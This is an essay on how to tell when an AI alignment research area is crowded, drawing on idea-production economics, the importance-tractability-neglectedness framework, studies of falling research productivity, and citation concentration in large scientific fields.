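# When an alignment research area becomes crowded and marginal returns fall

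## What does it mean for a research area to be crowded?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Some researchers train models to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, some study the insides of neural networks to explain what they do, and others build tests meant to catch models that deceive their users. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many of these researchers. Universities, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and philanthropic foundations also fund alignment work. The field once consisted of a few dozen people. Researchers now publish about a thousand conference papers a year in it, spread unevenly across its topics.

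With growth of that kind, people deciding where to work or what to fund need to know when an area has so many researchers that the next one would do more good elsewhere. Much of the evidence comes from older sciences and from bibliometrics, the statistical study of research publications, which counts papers, their authors and their citations. These counts show how much work an area attracts and how much notice other researchers take of it, but they are a poor guide to how useful the work is. They also cannot settle whether an area has too many people, because that depends on how much one more researcher would add, which nobody observes directly.

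### Average and marginal return

An area's average return is its total useful output divided by the number of people working in it. Its marginal return is the extra useful output that one more researcher, or one more dollar, would add. Suppose twenty people produce forty useful results a year, and a twenty-first would bring the total to forty-one. The average return is about two and the marginal return is one. The newcomer may well publish two results like everyone else, so their CV wouldn't show the lower marginal return. The area gains only one result because a colleague would have found the other anyway.

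A research area is crowded, or saturated, when one more researcher would add less there than in the best available alternative. Headcount alone therefore can't show whether an area is crowded. Five people may be too many for a hopeless problem, while a large problem with many answerable questions may need more than a thousand. An area can also become crowded without anyone joining it, if a new tool makes another area more productive. Falling marginal returns are not enough to make an area crowded, because returns fall as most areas grow, and a researcher gains nothing by moving to an area where they are even lower.

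### Duplication and depletion

Economists who study growth have a compact way to write down why returns fall. They call it the idea production function:

new ideas per year = c × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers working now, and A is the stock of ideas discovered so far. The constant c is the yearly output of one researcher when the stock equals one unit. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly output responds to the number of researchers, and φ (phi) measures how strongly it responds to the stock of ideas. The economist Charles Jones introduced a function of this form in 1995 to model the productivity of whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring the exponents, mentions later uses in computing hardware, agriculture and medicine.

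Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ is 1 and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. The usual explanation for the shortfall is that people working at the same time duplicate each other's findings, which economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so total output rises by 41% but output per researcher falls by 29% (1.41/2 ≈ 0.71). Differentiating the function with respect to R shows that the marginal return is always λ times the average, so at λ = 0.5 a newcomer adds half of what the average researcher appears to produce.

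*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates earlier estimates of λ, the exponent on research input. Most of them come from patents and national R&D data. They range from 0.10 to 0.85, with most under 0.5. I would not apply any one of these figures to alignment. λ also reflects more than duplication, because a simple headcount makes it look smaller if the people who join late are less able than those who came early. But all the estimates are below 1, which is some reason to expect a newcomer to add less than the average researcher.

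The other exponent, φ, describes how past discoveries affect researchers' productivity. When φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, which Ekerdt and Wu (2024) describe in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* as "standing on the shoulders of giants". When φ is below 0, the easier discoveries have already been made and the remaining ones take more work, which they describe as "fishing out". If the stock of ideas doubles, the same workforce finds 29% less in a year when φ = −0.5 and 41% more when φ = 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu count researchers in units of ability so that they don't mistake a decline in average ability for a decline in what is left to find.

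There is a trap here for readers of the growth literature. Jones wrote his equation for the growth rate of the stock, that is, new ideas as a proportion of old ones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Multiplying both sides by A gives the first equation, with φ = 1 − β and θ in place of c. With a constant workforce, the growth rate therefore falls whenever β is above 0, which can happen while φ is still positive. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the area finds 10 new things a year when its stock is 100. When the stock reaches 400, it finds 20 a year. The growth rate has fallen from 10% to 5%, and an economist might report that ideas have become harder to find, although each researcher finds twice as many as before. The absolute number of finds is usually more useful to someone deciding where to work.

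λ and φ are hard to separate using long-run trends. Suppose researchers and ideas both grow at steady rates. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, A^(−β) has to fall exactly as fast as R^λ rises, which happens when ideas grow λ/β times as fast as researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* makes this ratio central and calls it returns to research effort. But different pairs of exponents produce the same ratio. An area with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 has heavy duplication and benefits substantially from past work, while in an area with λ = 1 and β = 1 there is no duplication and past work neither helps nor hinders. In both, a workforce growing at 5% a year sustains ideas growing at 5% a year, so their trends would look identical.

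The difference matters because the two causes call for different responses. If half the researchers leave an area where λ is 0.5, output falls by only 29%, and each person who stays produces 41% more because fewer colleagues are duplicating their work. If λ is 1 and depletion is the only problem, the same departures halve output, and those who stay find things no faster than before. Departures slow any further depletion but don't replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

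Researchers can also reduce duplication without leaving the area, by announcing early what they are working on and dividing the questions between them. Such coordination does little for a depleted area, which needs a new method that brings hard problems within reach (a rise in c). Otherwise, researchers can move to an area where few people have looked. Duplication depends on who is working now, while depletion depends on all the work done so far, so an area can have one without the other. A fashionable new topic can have a lot of duplication and almost no depletion. A topic that a generation of researchers studied thoroughly and then abandoned is depleted, even though a count of its current researchers would suggest there is plenty left to find.

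### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Nobody choosing between two young areas knows λ and φ for either of them. Funders and career advisers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and work to where they do the most good, use a rougher method. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets it out in full. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and it credits the original framework to Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The idea is to split the good done by one extra person into three factors:

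- importance: good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability: share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

80,000 Hours calls the first two factors scale and solvability. When the three factors are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person, which is the marginal return. The third factor is one divided by the resources already in place, so one more person is a 20% increase for a group of five and a 1% increase for a group of a hundred.

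80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten. A problem with 100 full-time staff scores 8 for neglectedness, and one with 1,000 scores 6. If the other two scores are equal, an extra person is worth ten times as much on the problem with 100 staff under this framework. Tractability must be scored by judgement. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the tractability score began as a qualitative rating and then became the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would be expected to solve.

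The product is correct by definition because the terms cancel. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) observes that the three factors, defined this exactly, are no longer a heuristic, and that people probably do not apply them this way. Most people look at headcounts and prefer the smaller field. This shortcut works only if tractability does not vary much with size, so that a doubling solves about the same share of a problem whether it takes the field from five people to ten or from five hundred to a thousand. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, points out that 80,000 Hours' own tractability scores were nearly constant across its list of problems. Differences in neglectedness therefore account for much of the ranking.

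How crowded an area looks also depends on how narrowly it is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one that contains it, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". A researcher can make almost any subfield of alignment look empty by describing it narrowly enough. Another mistake is to ignore people who contribute without meaning to. Very little money goes directly to research on preventing the causes of ageing, yet 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress has probably come from the rest of biomedicine. It leaves this indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and corrects for it under tractability, reasoning that outsiders will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Anyone who counts only the people working directly on a problem, without making that correction, will overrate the field.

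### The case for logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave a theoretical argument for why each doubling should solve about the same share of problems. He considered an area with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, so that roughly as many need ten days' work as need a hundred or a thousand. He assumed that the harder problems are no more valuable on average than the easier ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than all the others.

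If researchers take the easiest problems first, they solve the ten-day problems before the hundred-day ones. The hundred-day problems are about as numerous and as valuable, so solving them all brings about the same benefit for ten times the work. Total benefit therefore rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in total work, and by a smaller fixed amount with each doubling, which means that it grows with the logarithm of total work.

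Real researchers do not work strictly from easy to hard, so Cotton-Barratt tried other orders. If they know everything and pick problems by the ratio of benefit to effort required, the argument still holds over a middle range. If they know nothing and spread their effort equally over all the problems, returns diminish somewhat more slowly. He tested that case on a hundred equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under the logarithmic rule, the marginal return after 1,000 units of work should be a fifth of what it was after 200, but in the model it was about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units it should have halved, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With two hundred problems the factor was 1.9, close to the predicted 2. The discrepancy arises because effort concentrates on fewer and fewer remaining problems. Cotton-Barratt doubted that real fields behave like that,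 since work in a field more often increases the number of questions people are asking.

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, makes a related argument about a single problem when nobody knows how much work it needs. Suppose a solution could take anything from one person-year to ten thousand, with every order of magnitude equally likely. That range contains about thirteen doublings, so each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The returns are logarithmic only in expectation, because the problem is actually solved at one moment or never.

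Suppose an area with n people produces value k × ln(n), where k is how much the area matters and ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal return is the derivative, k/n. Area A has k = 10 and 100 people, and Area B has k = 1 and 5 people.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (k) | 10 | 1 |
| People (n) | 100 | 5 |
| Average return, k × ln(n)/n | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Marginal return, k/n | 0.10 | 0.20 |

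The next person should join B, even though A matters ten times as much and has a higher average return. A funder who ranked the areas by results per person would wrongly favor A.

B's advantage disappears after about five people move there. The best division of the 105 people is in proportion to k, with about 95 in A and 10 in B, which makes the marginal returns roughly equal. Moving those five people raises the combined value of the two areas by only about 0.4%, so one person can double their own contribution by choosing B while hardly changing the total for the field.

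The answer also depends heavily on the shape of the returns curve. If we replace the logarithm with a square root (λ = 0.5) and keep everything else the same, the marginal return becomes k/(2√n), which is 0.5 in A and 0.22 in B. The next person should then join A, and the best division is about 104 to 1. With these numbers, the next person should join B only if λ is below about 0.23, and published estimates of λ fall both above and below that value. The comparison with those estimates is rough because λ describes a year's output and leaves out depletion, which would count against A if A has the longer history. Still, diminishing returns justify choosing the area with fewer people only if they diminish steeply enough.

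The logarithmic rule also depends on an area's history. Cotton-Barratt's argument is about all the work ever done in an area, but most applications use this year's headcount as n. Headcount tracks total work across fields that have grown at similar rates for similar lengths of time, but it understates the work already done on an abandoned topic with a long history and few current staff.

### Where the logarithmic rule fails

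Cotton-Barratt himself expected the approximation to break down near the beginning and the end of a field. The breakdown at the beginning is the bigger problem for alignment, because people often start new subfields. As n approaches zero, k/n implies an unlimited return, so the emptiest field would always be the best one to enter. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) draws on his research into obscure animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of baitfish, that seemingly nobody worked on. A new organisation would have no earlier knowledge to build on. Its staff would all be beginners, with no mentors to train them, and it would have to win over supporters who had never heard of the problem. In such a field, returns rise with size before they fall, and extra people achieve little until the field reaches a critical mass.

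When a research area needs a critical mass of people, the best choice for an individual can differ from the best choice for a funder. Suppose area B has five people and produces nothing until it has ten. One more person joining alone would add nothing, so an individual comparing marginal returns should stay in area A, but a funder who can hire five people at once should hire them for B. 80,000 Hours doubts that this effect is common at the level of whole problems, partly because early work on an untouched problem also shows whether the problem is worth pursuing. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within single organisations. Šimčikas calls his own point minor and says the value of such information can outweigh it. Neither offers measurements, so how many people a new research area needs remains a guess.

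All-or-nothing problems are another exception. Nine tenths of a proof may be worth very little, and so may nine tenths of a method for keeping a dangerous system under control if the missing tenth is the part that fails. When the required effort is unknown, the single-problem argument restores something like logarithmic returns in expectation. It doesn't when people know roughly how much effort is needed. For example, if a project needs about two hundred people, doubling from two to four achieves nothing unless others follow.

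Some areas are empty because they are hopeless. Hardly anybody works on antigravity, and one more physicist there would not help. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only if other people are neglecting the area for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this precise. It gives each area a value of k × ln(n), like the one in the example, but splits k into a part the newcomer can see and a part that only others know about. If other people choose at random, the newcomer can learn nothing about the hidden part from headcount, and small fields offer high marginal returns. If they are well informed and want what the newcomer wants, they have already moved until marginal returns are equal in every occupied area, and the areas they left empty are those where even the first person would achieve less than one more person would elsewhere.

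If the hundred people in area A chose well, there are ten people for each unit of k, so area B, with five people, has a k of 0.5. Its marginal return is then 0.1, the same as A's. The small headcount that made B attractive is also evidence that B is worth half of what the newcomer supposed. How far to revise the estimate depends on how much the newcomer trusts the judgment of the people who stayed away.

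The essay's remedy is to look for a reason the area is empty that is unrelated to how much good the work would do. Its main example is a difference in values. Funders who care less about an outcome than the newcomer does will underfund work on it even when they fully understand the work. For an alignment researcher, a comparable reason might be that a topic is hard to publish on, or that no company can sell the result. An area may also be empty because several good people tried it for two years and gave up. That reason does bear on how much good the work would do, and a headcount doesn't reveal it.

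## Does output per researcher fall as research effort grows?

If returns fall as areas fill up, output per researcher should decline wherever research effort has grown for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that decline almost everywhere they looked in the US economy. In their best-known case, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their figures are averages, so they don't directly measure the return on one more researcher. But when most people say a field is running out of ideas, they mean a long fall in this average. Two later groups of economists accept most of the numbers but dispute that they show ideas running out.

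### How to count researchers and ideas

An R&D budget pays for equipment and for people of very different ability. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues calculate an "effective number of researchers" by dividing each year's R&D spending by the average income of US men with a college degree. This is the number of graduates the money could have hired. A $10 million budget in a year when a graduate earns $50,000 counts as 200 researchers, even if the firm spent half of it on equipment. Firms pay weaker researchers less, so hiring them should raise this count by less than it raises a headcount.

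They measure output as a percentage growth rate:

research productivity = growth rate of A ÷ effective number of researchers

Here A is whatever the research improves, such as chip density or corn yield. Productivity is constant on this definition if a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing by the same percentage every year. This is a demanding standard, because a team that took a chip from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 in two years would later have to take it from 2 billion to 4 billion in two years with no extra staff. Bloom and colleagues chose it to test the assumption, made in many models of economic growth, that productivity is constant in this sense. They concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

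When growth is steady, productivity on this definition must fall by the same factor as research effort rises. The estimate for chips uses a constant growth rate of 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years, so an 18-fold rise in effort necessarily means an 18-fold fall in productivity. The estimate for the whole US economy uses growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. Research productivity there has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. The rise in research effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth for the remaining factor of just under 2.

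| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Yearly change in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23× | 41× | −5.1% |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18× | 18× | −6.8% |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23× | 52× | −9.9% |
| Soybeans (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23× | 19× | −7.3% |
| Cotton (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 11× | 3.8× | −3.4% |
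| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6.1× | 12× | −6.1% |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9× | 5× | −3.5% |
| All cancers (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 14× | 4.8× | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | 16× | 23× | −10.1% |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24× | 25× | −7.2% |

Research productivity across the US economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often just to keep growing at the same pace.

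The size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. The chip figure covers 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. When Bloom and colleagues count only the share of each firm's R&D that its patents suggest went into semiconductors, the factor drops to 8, and a broader count gives 26. Counting only Intel's research gives 347, because Intel was a tiny firm in 1971 and did 0.4% of the industry's research. Dividing all of alignment's progress by the staff of its fastest-growing lab would exaggerate the fall in the same way.

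For crops, the output is growth in yield per acre, which averaged around 1.5% a year, and the input is public and private spending on breeding and genetic modification. If the input also includes research on crop protection, such as herbicides, research effort grows more slowly and research productivity declines less. Cotton's research productivity then rises by 1.3% a year, the only increase in the paper's summary of results.

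The medical cases use different measures. For drugs, output is the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year, which has shown little trend. For diseases, output is the years of life saved by lower death rates. Data on spending by disease are hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues measure effort by the number of publications on the disease, or the number that report clinical trials. In 1985 each cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just over one. The choice of input matters a lot, because cancer productivity per publication of any kind fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. It also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas.

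Because case studies can be unrepresentative, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* also tracks listed US firms from 1980 to 2015, using growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a stand-in for ideas. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. Research productivity measured by sales rose in only 12% of the firms tracked for three decades. A firm's sales depend on much besides its research, so I would put less weight on these figures than on those for crops and medicine.

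Duplicated work could explain some of the decline. Bloom and colleagues set λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, to 1, which assumes no duplication. At λ = 0.5, a 23-fold rise in effort counts as a 4.8-fold rise, and the economy-wide fall shrinks from a factor of 41 to about 8.5. They call an adjustment of that size extreme, partly because duplication should be milder when a field grows gradually. But most estimates of λ in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* are below 0.5. Duplication could therefore explain much of the fall, though not all of it at λ = 0.5.

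### Percentages and absolute steps

Between 1971 and 2014, chips became about 3 million times as dense while research effort rose 18-fold. If we count transistors instead of doublings, the number each researcher added per chip in a year therefore grew more than 150,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment from an economics think tank, makes this objection using a figure of 25 times the researchers. It argues that, with chips already 32 million times as dense as in 1970, it is unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many people as the first doubling did.

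Whether the objection works for other cases depends on β, the exponent in Jones's growth-rate equation. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of A. Measured in absolute steps, output per researcher changes each year by roughly the growth rate of A times (1 − β), so it rises if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1.

For chips, β is 0.2 (7% divided by 35%). For the whole economy it is 3.4, because research productivity falls by about 5% a year while total factor productivity grows by only about 1.5%. For seed research it ranges from 2.5 in cotton to 7.2 in corn. When output is counted in absolute steps instead of percentage growth, output per researcher therefore rises for chips but still falls for the economy and for seed research. Corn yields have roughly doubled, so a 52-fold fall becomes roughly a 26-fold fall when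 output is counted in bushels. For listed firms, with sales as the output, β is 1.1, so a researcher adds about as many dollars of sales a year as before.

Chips therefore have one of the steeper falls in research productivity and the weakest diminishing returns of all the industries in the study. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to demand for better chips, which was so strong that firms kept adding researchers and pushed output per researcher down. A steep decline in research productivity may mean only that many people had good reason to join the field.

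Neither way of counting measures value. A transistor was worth far less in 2014 than in 1971, so the absolute count overstates how much the value of the chip industry's output grew. The medical cases mostly avoid this problem because they already use absolute counts, and a year of life was worth about as much in 2006 as in 1985. Research productivity fell in those cases too. A clinical trial is a rough unit of effort, but I think this is the paper's best evidence that useful output per unit of research can decline.

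### The composition effect

Output per researcher can also fall because researchers are less able on average, even if the work gets no harder. Economists call this a composition effect. Ekerdt and Wu argue that it explains a substantial part of the US decline. The share of the US workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017.

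They infer ability from pay. In their model, each person decides whether to go to college, and each graduate then chooses between research and another graduate job. Some people are good at research, some at other work and some at both. Whether an expansion of research raises or lowers researchers' average ability depends on how the last person to enter compares with the typical researcher. If the people who gain most from choosing research are also the best at it, they enter first, and an expansion brings in weaker people. But the people who gain most could instead be mediocre researchers who would be even worse at anything else, and an expansion would then raise the average.

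Ekerdt and Wu look at people who move between research and other work. Someone who leaves research for another job was probably close to indifferent between the two, and so resembles the last person to enter research. In a US government survey of college graduates that follows some people over time, researchers who left earned less than those who stayed, and people who moved into research earned more than the non-researchers who didn't. Together, these comparisons suggest that people on the borderline are weaker than the typical researcher but stronger than the typical graduate in other work.

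The survey data start only in the 1990s, so Ekerdt and Wu use the spread of earnings to estimate ability back to 1960. That spread has widened markedly among researchers and other graduates, as it would if colleges once took a narrow group of able people and now take a much wider range. This expansion of college education accounts for most of the estimated fall in researchers' average ability. But researchers have also become a smaller share of graduates, which on its own slightly raised their average ability.

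The spread of earnings is the weaker half of the argument. Ekerdt and Wu hold the distribution of ability in the population fixed, so in their model a wider spread of pay among researchers can only come from a change in who becomes a researcher. If employers began to pay more for the same difference in skill, the model would wrongly show a fall in ability.

In an appendix dated July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that does not rely on pay. They compare scientists and engineers from two surveys of young Americans that began in 1979 and 1997. The later group's scores on an armed forces aptitude test were lower and more varied, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Among inventors early in their careers, those whose first patent came in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution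 that the newer inventors may be less experienced rather than less able, for instance because they have more to learn before they can contribute. A newer version of the main paper, which Ekerdt and Wu list as revised and resubmitted to the *American Economic Review*, extends the data to 2021 and again finds that average ability fell by half.

Bloom and colleagues divided spending by the average pay of graduates, which may not correct for falling ability. If graduates in general became less able as colleges expanded, their average pay rose more slowly than the price of a given amount of skill, and the division gives something close to a headcount. Ekerdt and Wu's appendix supports this by showing that their headcount of researchers and the effective number in Bloom and colleagues have grown similarly since 1960.

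Even so, the economy-wide measure fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, so a halving of ability would leave a factor of 4 to be explained by duplication, depletion and everything else. Ekerdt and Wu accept that ideas are also getting harder to find. Their main disagreement is about the future. Average ability should stop falling once research stops taking a growing share of the workforce, but depletion would continue. Separating the two effects raises the long-run growth rate that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85.

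### Patents and the step from ideas to growth

Bloom and colleagues observe ideas directly only in the case of new drugs. Otherwise they observe crop yields, death rates, sales and national productivity, and assume that ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private firms from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately how many patents firms get for their R&D and how much growth goes with those patents.

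Patents per inflation-adjusted R&D dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed firms, which Bloom and colleagues used for their firm-level evidence, the ratio ended lower than it began. Listed firms' share of patents also fell from 63% to 55%, so a study limited to them misses more of the country's inventions over time.

Patenting also became more responsive to R&D spending. A firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% tended to get about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and nearly 5% more in the 2010s. Because both increases are below 10%, an extra dollar was associated with fewer patents than the average dollar in both periods. These are correlations, and whatever led a firm to spend more may also have led it to patent more.

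The link between patents and growth has held up as well. In the late 1970s, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. After allowing for each firm's patents, size and age, Fort and colleagues find that the growth firms had in common weakened after the early 2000s. They suggest that ideas may spread less easily between firms, or that changes in market structure are responsible, but their data cannot distinguish between such causes.

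The strength of this evidence depends on how well patents measure the supply of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret and file some patents mainly to block competitors. To allow for differences in patent quality, Fort and colleagues also count citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both measures were higher per R&D dollar at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back.

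The changing mix of firms is a bigger problem. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from above 70% to 30%, as the share from software, professional services and other sectors grew. If a software firm needs less R&D per patent than a chemical firm, this shift will raise patents per dollar even if research hasn't become easier in any field. This is another composition effect, and it makes research look easier instead of harder.

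Comparisons within the same firm over time avoid most of that problem, and their evidence is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Fort and colleagues looked for a downward trend in patenting common to all firms, after accounting for research spending. They found a clear one in only 2 of 18 combinations of measures, but one of those was the simplest, patents granted against R&D spending.

The two papers also use different standards for research productivity. Fort and colleagues count patents, an absolute measure, while Bloom and colleagues expect constant research effort to produce constant percentage growth. R&D spending roughly tripled over Fort and colleagues' period, so the growth rate of the patent stock would have had to triple to meet Bloom and colleagues' standard. Patents per dollar can rise even if that growth rate doesn't triple, so both sets of findings can be true.

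### What carries over to alignment

Progress in machine learning can be measured, much like chip density, by the computing power a program needs to reach a fixed score on a test. Economists can use this measure to estimate λ/β, the returns to research effort. For example, if efficiency doubled every year while effort grew by 50% a year, the ratio would be about 1.7. Effort is harder to measure than efficiency. Machine learning researchers spend heavily on computing power for experiments, so counting only people will attribute to them gains that came from bigger computers. The ratio also describes only how fast systems come to need less computing power to run or train, which has little bearing on whether they do what their users intend.

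Alignment has no agreed unit of output, and whether output per researcher falls can depend on the unit chosen. Suppose a team halves the rate at which a model helps with dangerous requests every year, from 40% to 20% to 10% to 5%. The team's productivity is constant if measured by percentage reduction, but in absolute terms it halves each year, from 20 percentage points to 10 to 5. (For chips, the percentage measure made progress look worse.) If the number of dangerous requests stays the same, the absolute measure is right, because each year's work prevents half as many harmful answers as the last. If the number of requests doubles every year, each year's work prevents the same number of harmful answers, so the team's productivity hasn't fallen.

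Papers per researcher is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative. Bloom and colleagues used publications to measure the effort going into medical research rather than its output. If everyone in an area writes two papers a year, papers per researcher will stay constant whether or not any model becomes safer.

Fort and colleagues' two steps are also useful for studying alignment research. Researchers might find new ways to detect deception as fast as before, while companies use few of them. Someone who looked only at how released models behave could then conclude that alignment research had run out of ideas, when the problem was adoption, which more researchers would do little to fix.

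Rapid hiring could also lower output per researcher in alignment without any depletion. Suppose fifty people work in an area and each produces two useful results a year. The area then hires 150 newcomers, who produce one each. Total output rises from 100 to 250, but output per researcher falls from 2 to 1.25, even though the problems are no harder, nobody duplicates work, and the original fifty produce as much as before. The average will climb back towards 2 as the newcomers learn if they are merely inexperienced, but will stay at 1.25 if they are less able.

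Newcomers to alignment could also be stronger than the researchers already there. Ekerdt and Wu's conclusion that newcomers are weaker is based on the pay of American graduates and may not hold here. The first people in the field may have joined because they were worried about AI, when the work offered little money or status, and better pay may since have attracted stronger researchers. If the 150 newcomers produced three results each, the average would rise to 2.75 results per researcher, and the increase could hide real depletion.

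Following the same people over time would help distinguish these cases. If the original fifty still produce two results a year each, the average has fallen because of composition. If their own output has dropped to 1.25, depletion or duplication is more likely, unless they now spend much of their time training the newcomers. The cause matters more than the average to someone deciding whether to join, because a researcher as good as the original fifty would still add two results a year if composition explains the fall, while even the best researcher would add less than they could have before if the area is depleted.

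## Do large fields have trouble taking up new ideas?

Duplication and depletion limit what researchers find, but a field can also waste good ideas after someone has found them, because the people who could build on them never notice. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) argues that this happens when a field publishes too many papers. Chu and Evans studied about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, grouped into the 241 subjects used by the Web of Science, a commercial citation database. Their data show fairly clearly that citations in large fields concentrate on a few well-known papers. It is much less clear whether new ideas suffer as a result, partly because they measure new ideas with an index that bibliometricians now dispute.

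### Attention as a scarce resource

One of the two mechanisms Chu and Evans propose is overload. Readers and reviewers who can't keep up with a field judge each new paper by how it relates to papers they already know. An idea that fits none of them is less likely to get published, read or cited, so authors learn to present their work as an extension of a famous paper, which adds to that paper's citations.

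The other reason is that new ideas compete with each other. In a small field, a good paper gathers readers gradually. A few people cite it, their readers find it in the reference lists, and some of those readers cite it too. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile. If sand falls one grain at a time, a single grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If the sand pours down, many small avalanches run into each other and none travels far.

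Large fields may have trouble taking up new ideas, even though more papers usually come with more readers, because any two researchers are less likely to have read the same new papers. Suppose each researcher reads 100 of the year's papers, chosen at random. In a field with 1,000 papers, any two researchers will have read about 10 of the same ones. With 10,000 papers they will have about one in common, and with 100,000 most pairs will have none. If the number of researchers grows in step with the number of papers, each paper has as many readers as before, but those readers seldom meet anyone else who has read it, and the only papers everybody knows are the famous older ones.

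The citation data fit this account. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, while the share of the less-cited half fell from 44% to just over 20%. The list of top papers also changes less in large fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each subject every year and measured the correlation between consecutive rankings, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

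In the largest fields, the top papers on average lose no citations year to year. Papers just outside the top 1% lose about 17% a year, and those ranked lower lose about a quarter. A new paper there also has a smaller chance of ever joining the most-cited 0.1%. Papers that do join take a median of nine years in a field of 1,000 papers but less than one year in a field of 100,000, which is too fast for readers to have found them through other papers' reference lists. "It is predetermined socially rather than scholarly," Chu told Axios in *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021).

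Luck could produce some of this pattern. Two papers that would normally get 10 and 12 citations a year will often swap places by chance, while two that would get 1,000 and 1,200 almost never will. Rankings should therefore be steadier in large fields even if people read in the same way. Papers that reach the top by luck also tend to drop back the next year, which would make the top papers in small fields seem to fade faster. But luck can't explain why the top papers' share of citations is greater in larger fields, because chance makes small counts more unequal.

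Evidence on citation concentration is mixed outside Chu and Evans's data. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) reports that citations became less concentrated in the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences, over a century in which all of them grew. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (2023) describes the long-run trend as still debated. Citations could become less concentrated across science as a whole while becoming more concentrated within its largest fields, but the 2008 result makes it harder to argue that growth alone causes concentration.

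### Field size or the passage of time?

Large fields tend to be old. A young field may try many directions, settle on a productive set of ideas, and then grow because those ideas work. In that case, the fixed list of famous papers would cause the growth rather than result from it.

In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans try to separate size from age by comparing each subject with itself in different years and including the calendar year in the regression. After accounting for time and lasting differences between subjects in this way, a tenfold increase in papers goes with a rise of 0.09 in the year-to-year correlation of the top 50, about the same as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase goes with a rise of 0.18, a little over a third of the raw difference of 0.49.

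They also checked whether a new generation of researchers was responsible. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top 1% paper when the field was ten times larger. The field's size when the author started out mattered far less. Experienced researchers evidently change their habits too, as the overload explanation predicts.

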